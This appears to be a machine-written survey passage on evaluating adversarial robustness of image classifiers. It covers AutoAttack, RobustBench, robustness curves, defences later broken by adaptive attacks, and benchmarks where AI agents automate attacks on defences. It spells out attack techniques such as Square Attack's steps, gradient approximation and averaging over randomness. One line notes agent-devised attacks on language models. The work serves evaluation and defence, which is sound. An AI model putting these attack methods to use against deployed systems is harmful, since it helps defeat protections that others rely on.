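Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 2. The DLR is −3/8. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the lead grows from 3 to 300 and the computed cross-entropy gradient becomes zero, but the DLR is still −3/8. The DLR becomes positive once the predicted label changes.

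AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss. It replaces the highest wrong-class logit in the numerator with the target's logit, and the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Outside MNIST, targeting made the attack stronger on 35 of 36 networks, and it lowered one network's accuracy under attack from 48.4 to 35.9 per cent.

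The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, average accuracy was 54.8 per cent under PGD with cross-entropy, using the setting that most often worked best. It was 54.0 per cent under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5 per cent under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

FAB, also in a targeted form, looks for the nearest boundary point instead of the highest loss. Square Attack needs no gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, assume that the attacker sees the network's scores for all classes, which reveal more than the bare labels that HopSkipJump uses. The L-infinity version works as follows:

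1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε.
3. Query the scores. Keep the change if it reduced the lead of the correct class, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that gradually shrink.

A square that covers 5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, for example, is 7 pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small blocks of neighbouring pixels. They always use the full perturbation budget because successful L-infinity perturbations usually push nearly every value to its limit. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image.

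The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives the accuracy that remained after each part attacked Mądry and colleagues' two networks and three other defended CIFAR-10 networks. Atzmon, Chan and Xiao published those three with their colleagues in 2019 and 2020.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
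| Mądry, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Atzmon's network, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so the first attack had very little effect. FAB failed on every image with Xiao's network, where Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack. Chan's network shows the opposite pattern. The last column is lower than all the others because the attacks succeed on partly different sets of images.

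Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. The accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported on all but one, and more than ten points lower on 13. On the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of PGD. AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples, and other attacks have lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by another half a point.

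### Which networks RobustBench admits

A standard attack only allows fair comparisons between networks on which it works. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, present a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and they admit a network only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
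- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and no standard attack tests them reliably. The leaderboard therefore excludes them, including randomised defences, some of which may work. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and they plan to relax them if a reliable test appears.

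Developers must also have published a paper on their method and share their network's weights, so that the organisers can run the attack themselves. Entries without weights can appear for a time, marked as unverified. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

The organisers also look for signs that AutoAttack has missed adversarial examples. An attack with access to the weights should do at least as well as one that uses only the scores, so the software prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses only the scores, lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks have finished. Xiao's network triggered this warning, and when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, the network's accuracy fell from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy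 anyone has found, and outsiders can submit attacks designed for a particular network.

### The leading networks and their clean accuracy

In early 2021, the best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56 per cent at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 98 networks listed for this budget in July 2026. The best, published by Amini and colleagues in 2024, had 75.28 per cent robust accuracy and 93.6 per cent clean accuracy. Bunzel reported that the most recent model in RobustBench dated from 2024.

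The leaderboard doesn't show how accurate a network would have been without a defence. The best ordinary classifier Bunzel found for CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of test images, so the most robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. The next table gives averages for all 186 networks in four divisions of the leaderboard. The last two columns show how many percentage points the robust networks' clean accuracy falls below that of the best ordinary classifier, and then below that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

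| Images and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Behind the best | Behind a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column better estimates how much clean accuracy is lost to robust training, since the best ordinary classifiers also use stronger designs. The estimate is still rough. For 94 of the networks, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design, so Bunzel substituted a related one. With exact matches only, the loss falls to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and rises slightly to 7.9 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. About a quarter of the robust networks in that CIFAR-10 division also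 had extra training data, which usually raises clean accuracy and so makes the loss look smaller.

The loss of clean accuracy in robust networks has shrunk over time. On CIFAR-10, their average clean accuracy rose from 87.0 per cent for networks from 2019 to 91.4 per cent for those from 2024. On CIFAR-100, however, even the ten most robust networks averaged 21 points below the best ordinary classifier.

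### Robustness as a curve

Robust accuracy is measured at a single perturbation budget ε. The robustness–perturbation curve, ρ(ε), gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Running a minimum-norm attack once on each image is enough to estimate the whole curve, since the images' distances to the decision boundary determine it.

Suppose two networks classify the same five images correctly, with these L2 distances to the boundary:

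| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Network B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.80 |
| Larger of the two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.92 |

At a budget of 0.5, network A has a robust accuracy of 100 per cent and network B 60 per cent. At 0.75, A falls to 20 per cent and B stays at 60. A leaderboard would therefore rank A first at a budget of 0.5 but B first at 0.75.

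The area under the curve equals the average distance, if an image that the network gets wrong without any attack counts as zero. Cinà and colleagues use this area to score attacks. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool has found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the best available estimate of the true curve. An attack's optimality on one network is

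(ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the frontier),

where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas stop at ε₀. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. If the distances in the table for network B are the frontier, ε₀ is 1.3. An attack that finds the same distances except for 0.9 on the second image has an area of 0.90, so its optimality is (1.3 − 0.90)/(1.3 − 0.80), or 80 per cent. The global score is the average over several networks.

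### How close attacks come to the frontier

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, limiting each to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that take a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the best global scores were 98.4 per cent in L0, 93.2 in L1, 92.9 in L2 and 97.6 in L-infinity. Because these scores are all below 100 per cent, even the strongest attacks overestimate some distances to the decision boundary.

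DDN ranked at the top in L2, so it is a strong attack even though Scionis and colleagues' procedure did not select it. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step. None of the winners used a fixed step size.

The software can matter as much as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10 in L1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 per cent in its original code and about 26 per cent in another library. That library started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code was weaker, scoring 36.2 per cent in L2 and 39.1 in L-infinity, while a different library reached 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss and the other library used the DLR loss. Two evaluators who report results "under Auto-PGD" may therefore have run tests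 of very different strength.

Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks that together approach the frontier, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They selected the attacks using 17 defended networks and compared the sets with AutoAttack on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The table gives the results for the 12,000-pass limit.

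| Norm | Networks on which the new set did at least as well, by optimality over the whole curve | The same, by robust accuracy at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the new sets of attacks are clearly better in L2. On one ImageNet network, they reduced accuracy at the standard L2 budget from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent. In L-infinity, which most published evaluations use, AutoAttack is still slightly ahead at the standard budget, by two images in a thousand on average.

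The comparison over whole curves favours the new sets for two reasons. The frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the sets. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at about ten budgets and join the results with straight lines. The comparison at the standard budget avoids both problems, but it favours AutoAttack, which was designed for a single budget. All the attacks in the new sets need gradients. They could fail together on a network with masked gradients, and the sets include no gradient-free attack like Square Attack to reveal the failure.

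AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the network, so robust networks take longer to test. Across the 13 networks, its average number of passes per image in L-infinity ranged from 192 to 6,691.

### How far the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten L2 perturbation budgets. For 17 of the networks, the best and worst ranks were at least five places apart. On ImageNet, with L-infinity budgets, they were at least two places apart for all ten networks.

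Some of this movement is unsurprising. At a budget near zero, networks rank almost entirely by clean accuracy, and at a very large budget every network's accuracy is close to zero, so tiny differences decide the order. Changes in rank just beyond a leaderboard's chosen budget matter more. In L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks that changed places there, on ImageNet. An L2 example from CIFAR-10 is more striking. At the standard budget of 0.5, a network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 71.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, and one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together kept 58.9 per cent. At larger budgets, the second network overtook the first.

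To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues define a Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves, which gives a defence frontier. A network's index is

area under the network's curve / area under the defence frontier.

In the example with five images, the frontier is the last row of the table. Network A scores 0.68/0.92, or 74 per cent, and network B scores 0.80/0.92, or 87 per cent. Of the two real networks, the one that leads at the standard budget has an index of 59.5 per cent, and the other has 60.4 per cent.

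The index avoids an arbitrary budget, but it still favours some kinds of robustness over others. Network B scores higher because three of its images are very far from the boundary, but a user who expects perturbations of size 0.5 would be better off with network A. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use. The index also depends on which other networks are in the pool, since adding a network can raise the frontier and lower the other networks' scores.

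They suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new network with an established one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new network, because further attacks can only lower its curve. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, so the decision is safe only if the longer attack came close to the true distances on that network.

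### What one small budget leaves out

Changing the norm can affect a ranking more than changing the budget. The CIFAR-10 network with the best index in L-infinity ranked between 13th and 16th of 20 in the other three norms. It kept 66.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but only 9.1 per cent at an L1 budget of 12, which is enough to change 12 of the image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1. The network with the best L1 index was also near the top in L0 and L2 but came 16th in L-infinity. RobustBench has leaderboards for L2 and L-infinity perturbations, but none for the sparse ones that L0 and L1 measure.

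Real attackers need not keep to any of these norms. They can rotate an image, shift its colours or cover part of it with a printed patch. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023), as described in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the attack that worked best on each of them, the networks did worse than random guessing. This test is very demanding, and its result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were.

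Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations in these norms "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score does not make a network safe to deploy. They still defend the fixed budget. It is meant to be small enough that no permitted perturbation changes the correct label, so any change in the network's prediction is an error. It also matches the budget that developers used in training. An earlier benchmark, *DeepSec*, drew criticism for testing networks against perturbations they had not been trained for and for allowing excessively large ones. Small-norm robustness also seems related to other useful properties. Leaderboard networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on blurred or noisy images and on similar photographs from other sources, although higher clean accuracy probably explains part of this.

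The assumption that a perturbed image keeps its original label holds for most images at 8/255, but not for the 727 CIFAR-10 test images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid after AutoAttack had perturbed them. A network that gave the original label for such an image would get credit for a wrong answer. This happens more often at larger budgets, which is an argument against averaging over the whole curve. The Defense Optimality Index includes every budget up to the largest distance at which any network in the pool still resists attack, and many images perturbed that far may no longer show their original class.

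## Defences that failed when attacked again

AutoAttack is less reliable on networks that hide their gradients. Testing these networks requires an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs after studying how the defence works. Researchers have re-tested many published defences this way, and most had left the decision boundary about as close to the images as before. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of defences that adaptive attacks later broke, including ten methods for detecting adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017.

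### Defensive distillation and the saturated softmax

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from the usual labels, and the second learns from the first network's probabilities, such as 80 per cent "seven" and 20 per cent "one". While each network trains, the softmax divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The second network then classifies new images with T set back to 1. Because its logits were divided by T during training, it learned to make them about T times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's test with T at 100, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 without distillation.

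A two-class example shows how this hides a nearby boundary. Suppose an image is 0.1 from the boundary in L2, and the correct class's logit leads the other by 2. If this lead falls evenly to zero at the boundary, its slope is 20. The length of the cross-entropy gradient is the slope times the probability of the wrong class, 1/(1 + e^lead). At the image, that is 20 × 0.119, or about 2.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the boundary in place but raises the lead to 200 and the slope to 2,000.

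| Distance left to the boundary | Lead, ordinary logits | Gradient length | Lead, logits 100 times larger | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 | 200 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴, which rounds to 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 20 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 9.9 | 2 | 238 |

At 0.01 from the boundary, the gradient is about two million times smaller than in the ordinary network. It becomes large only in roughly the last hundredth of the way to the boundary, and an attack that starts with a gradient of zero never reaches that region.

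Distillation looked very effective at first. An early attack that changes a few pixels at a time had succeeded on 91 per cent of MNIST digits at a temperature of 1, but on only 0.5 per cent at 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also withstood FGSM. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner modified the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by the temperature again before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of digits on the distilled network, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86 per cent and changed 45 pixels.

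Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses logits, then succeeded on every image under the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Its average targeted L2 perturbation was larger than on ordinary networks (2.2 against 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10), so distillation may have moved the boundary slightly. Saturation does not fully explain the earlier failures, because FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not say why.

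### Two rounds of re-testing

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to withstand attackers who know the weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their results held up.

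Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen later defences, twelve of them for images, and substantially weakened every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

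### Steps without a useful gradient

Some defences contain a step whose derivative is useless to an attacker. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and the code stays the same until the value passes 0.7. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, although a small change in the pixel value can still alter the network's input.

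Athalye and colleagues run such a network normally to get its output, but replace the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the approximation is a set of ramps. Because JPEG compression returns an image much like the original, they compute the gradient as if the compression did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still reaches the boundary over many iterations.

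At an L-infinity budget of 0.031, this attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding from 80 to 30 per cent. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47 per cent accuracy. The encoding had probably weakened the attack used in training too, so the network never learned to resist the perturbations a better attack would find.

A smooth approximation is not always available. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the logits jump. The gradient is correct at the point where it is computed but useless a short distance away. Averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around the image gave a usable direction for the attack, and accuracy fell from a reported 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

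Two of the 2018 defences assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. A new attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46 per cent to 9 per cent. Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with a similar image from a generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. The actual step was imperfect and altered them, so a second attack succeeded only 45 per cent of the time. Moving an image back to a learned manifold therefore doesn't guarantee the right label. But a generator may produce images that never occur naturally, so this result doesn't contradict the squiggle experiments, where the manifold was known.

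### Randomness

If a defence changes the image at random before classifying it, each gradient reflects only one random choice, so a perturbation that follows it may fail on the next. One 2018 defence resized each photograph to a random size and added a random border. Its designers dismissed an attack on the full range of choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at every step, and accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

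One defence blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's outputs. An attack on it has to include this averaging in its search for a perturbation. The defence's designers instead ran several ineffective attacks separately and averaged the finished perturbations. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step, accuracy under attack fell from about 57 to 43.9 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent that the same network kept without the defence.

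Randomness can also make a classifier less accurate. One defence in the 2020 group gave such variable answers that it misclassified unperturbed images 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could submit the same unperturbed image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

### Too few steps

One group of networks, trained to disagree with one another about the wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The designers had used ten attack steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original image, a pixel value could reach its limit only if every step went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues improved the search in stages:

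| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and colleagues' 2019 attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not make it succeed on the last 10 per cent of images, but an attack that approaches the decision boundary from the other side did succeed on them. Without that result, the lack of progress after 250 steps could have been mistaken for evidence that those images were safe.

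Programming errors can have a similar effect. In another defence's code, PGD took steps proportional to the gradient instead of using only its sign, so it hardly moved when the network was confident. The attack succeeded on 8.5 per cent of images with a cross-entropy loss and on more than 32 per cent with a logit-difference loss. When PGD is implemented correctly, the two losses usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other.

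### Losses that do not match the defence

An attack can also raise its loss without getting closer to a wrong answer. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied has a separate detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but the answer stays the same if all the scores rise equally. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others, and accuracy fell from 55 to 37 per cent.

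Standard attacks can fail against detectors because their perturbations have recognisable side effects. Random noise easily changes the label of an image made by a minimum-norm attack, and the network is often unusually confident about an image made by PGD. One defence looked for both signs and was reported to catch 71.4 per cent of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues then made adversarial images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, with and without added noise. These images always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of them.

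Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, deliberately exploits a mismatch between the output an attack tries to change and the network's final answer. The network has two outputs for every class, a real one and a decoy, and each training image is used once with the real label and once with the decoy label. The final answer is the class whose two probabilities have the highest sum. An attack that only tries to change the top output can stop at the decoy for the correct class, which still counts as a correct answer. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.2 per cent, higher than the 84.3 per cent of an undefended network with no attack. An attack on the summed probabilities would be a much better test of where the boundary is.

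### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The same problems have appeared in newer defences. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classification. Talluri describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025), who found that the defence's robustness collapsed once the attack computed gradients correctly through the whole process and sampled its randomness enough times. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this.

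Talluri also describes a 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues found that TRADES, the variant of adversarial training discussed earlier, led to gradient masking under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty strength. A network trained with a sound method can therefore still need careful testing. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem in defences meant to prevent attackers from reconstructing training images. Simple adaptive attacks recovered substantially more than the usual fixed ones.

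Adversarial training has survived repeated attempts to break it, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly to large models.

### AI agents as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test how far AI agents could automate them. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within a fixed budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its level without an attack. The benchmark contains 24 defences rewritten as clear programming exercises and 51 implementations from real research code.

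The strongest combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises but only 37 per cent of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 per cent of the exercises and 30 per cent of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 and 13 per cent. The two models were 4 percentage points apart on the exercises but 17 apart on the real defences, so exercises are a poor guide to performance on real code.

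Most failures to break a defence had little to do with finding the decision boundary. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tracked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress on the 51 real defences. The model got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 successfully with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to follow. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library.

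Newer models have long surpassed these, but no later benchmark results seem to be public. The benchmark's online log of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents would probably break well over 37 per cent of the real defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attacks devised by agents outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

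### Reading robustness from an attack's path

Researchers usually record only whether a PGD attack succeeded, though its intermediate steps might also show how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD paths for three small networks that classify 28 by 28 pixel images of clothing. One was trained normally, and two were trained adversarially with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

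| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at budget 0.1 | Accuracy at budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss rose along similar curves for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. Their accuracy differed by 60 percentage points at a budget of 0.2, so Durgule concludes that the loss curve is not a reliable measure of robustness. However, the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust, so one would expect similar curves.

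The results for gradient direction support the conclusion better. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2. The steadiness of the gradient direction therefore doesn't indicate whether a network is robust.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the three networks most clearly. This is partly true by definition, since images that survive all 20 steps are the ones that count towards accuracy under that attack. The step count also has the same weakness as robust accuracy, which is that an image can survive just because the attack has stalled. Durgule did not test any networks with masked gradients.

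The path a search takes can still help to diagnose why it failed. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the network that keeps only the largest outputs, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance, so they averaged over many nearby points.

### Checks that expose a weak evaluation

The simplest check is to run the attack with more steps and more random starts. If accuracy keeps falling, the original search had not finished. If it stops falling, the search may have finished or may be stuck, as the 10 per cent plateau in the table above illustrates.

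A second check is to enlarge the budget until accuracy must reach zero. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can be right on more than 10 per cent of a balanced ten-class test set. One defence in the 2020 group reportedly kept an accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at this budget. This proved that its designers' attack was failing, although they saw the decline from higher accuracies as evidence against gradient masking. The cause was a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials. Removing it and using a stronger attack reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57 to under 5 per cent. An attack can pass this check and still be flawed if it finds distant parts of the boundary but overlooks nearer ones.

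Label-only attacks can find the decision boundary even when a defence masks gradients, but they may run out of queries or get inconsistent labels from a random defence. One defence randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, and its designers reported that it withstood a label-only attack. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged gradients over the random deletions and cut the accuracy of the defence's adversarially trained version from 50 to 32 per cent.

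Adversarial examples made on another network are a further check because they need no gradients from the defended one. In the original tests of thermometer encoding, transferred examples lowered accuracy to 67 per cent, while the direct attack left it at 80 per cent. This was a warning sign, because the direct attack could use the defended network itself and should have done better. However, Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50 per cent robust accuracy or less.

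Passing all of these checks does not prove that an evaluation is sound. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than repeated ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

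The checklist of five signs of masked gradients came with a warning that it might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. They tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, one version kept 63.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.9 per cent for an adversarially trained network without the noise. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, its accuracy fell to 48.0 per cent, so the apparent gain came from masked gradients. They recommend adding this averaging to the checks, though they expect some cases to escape detection even then.
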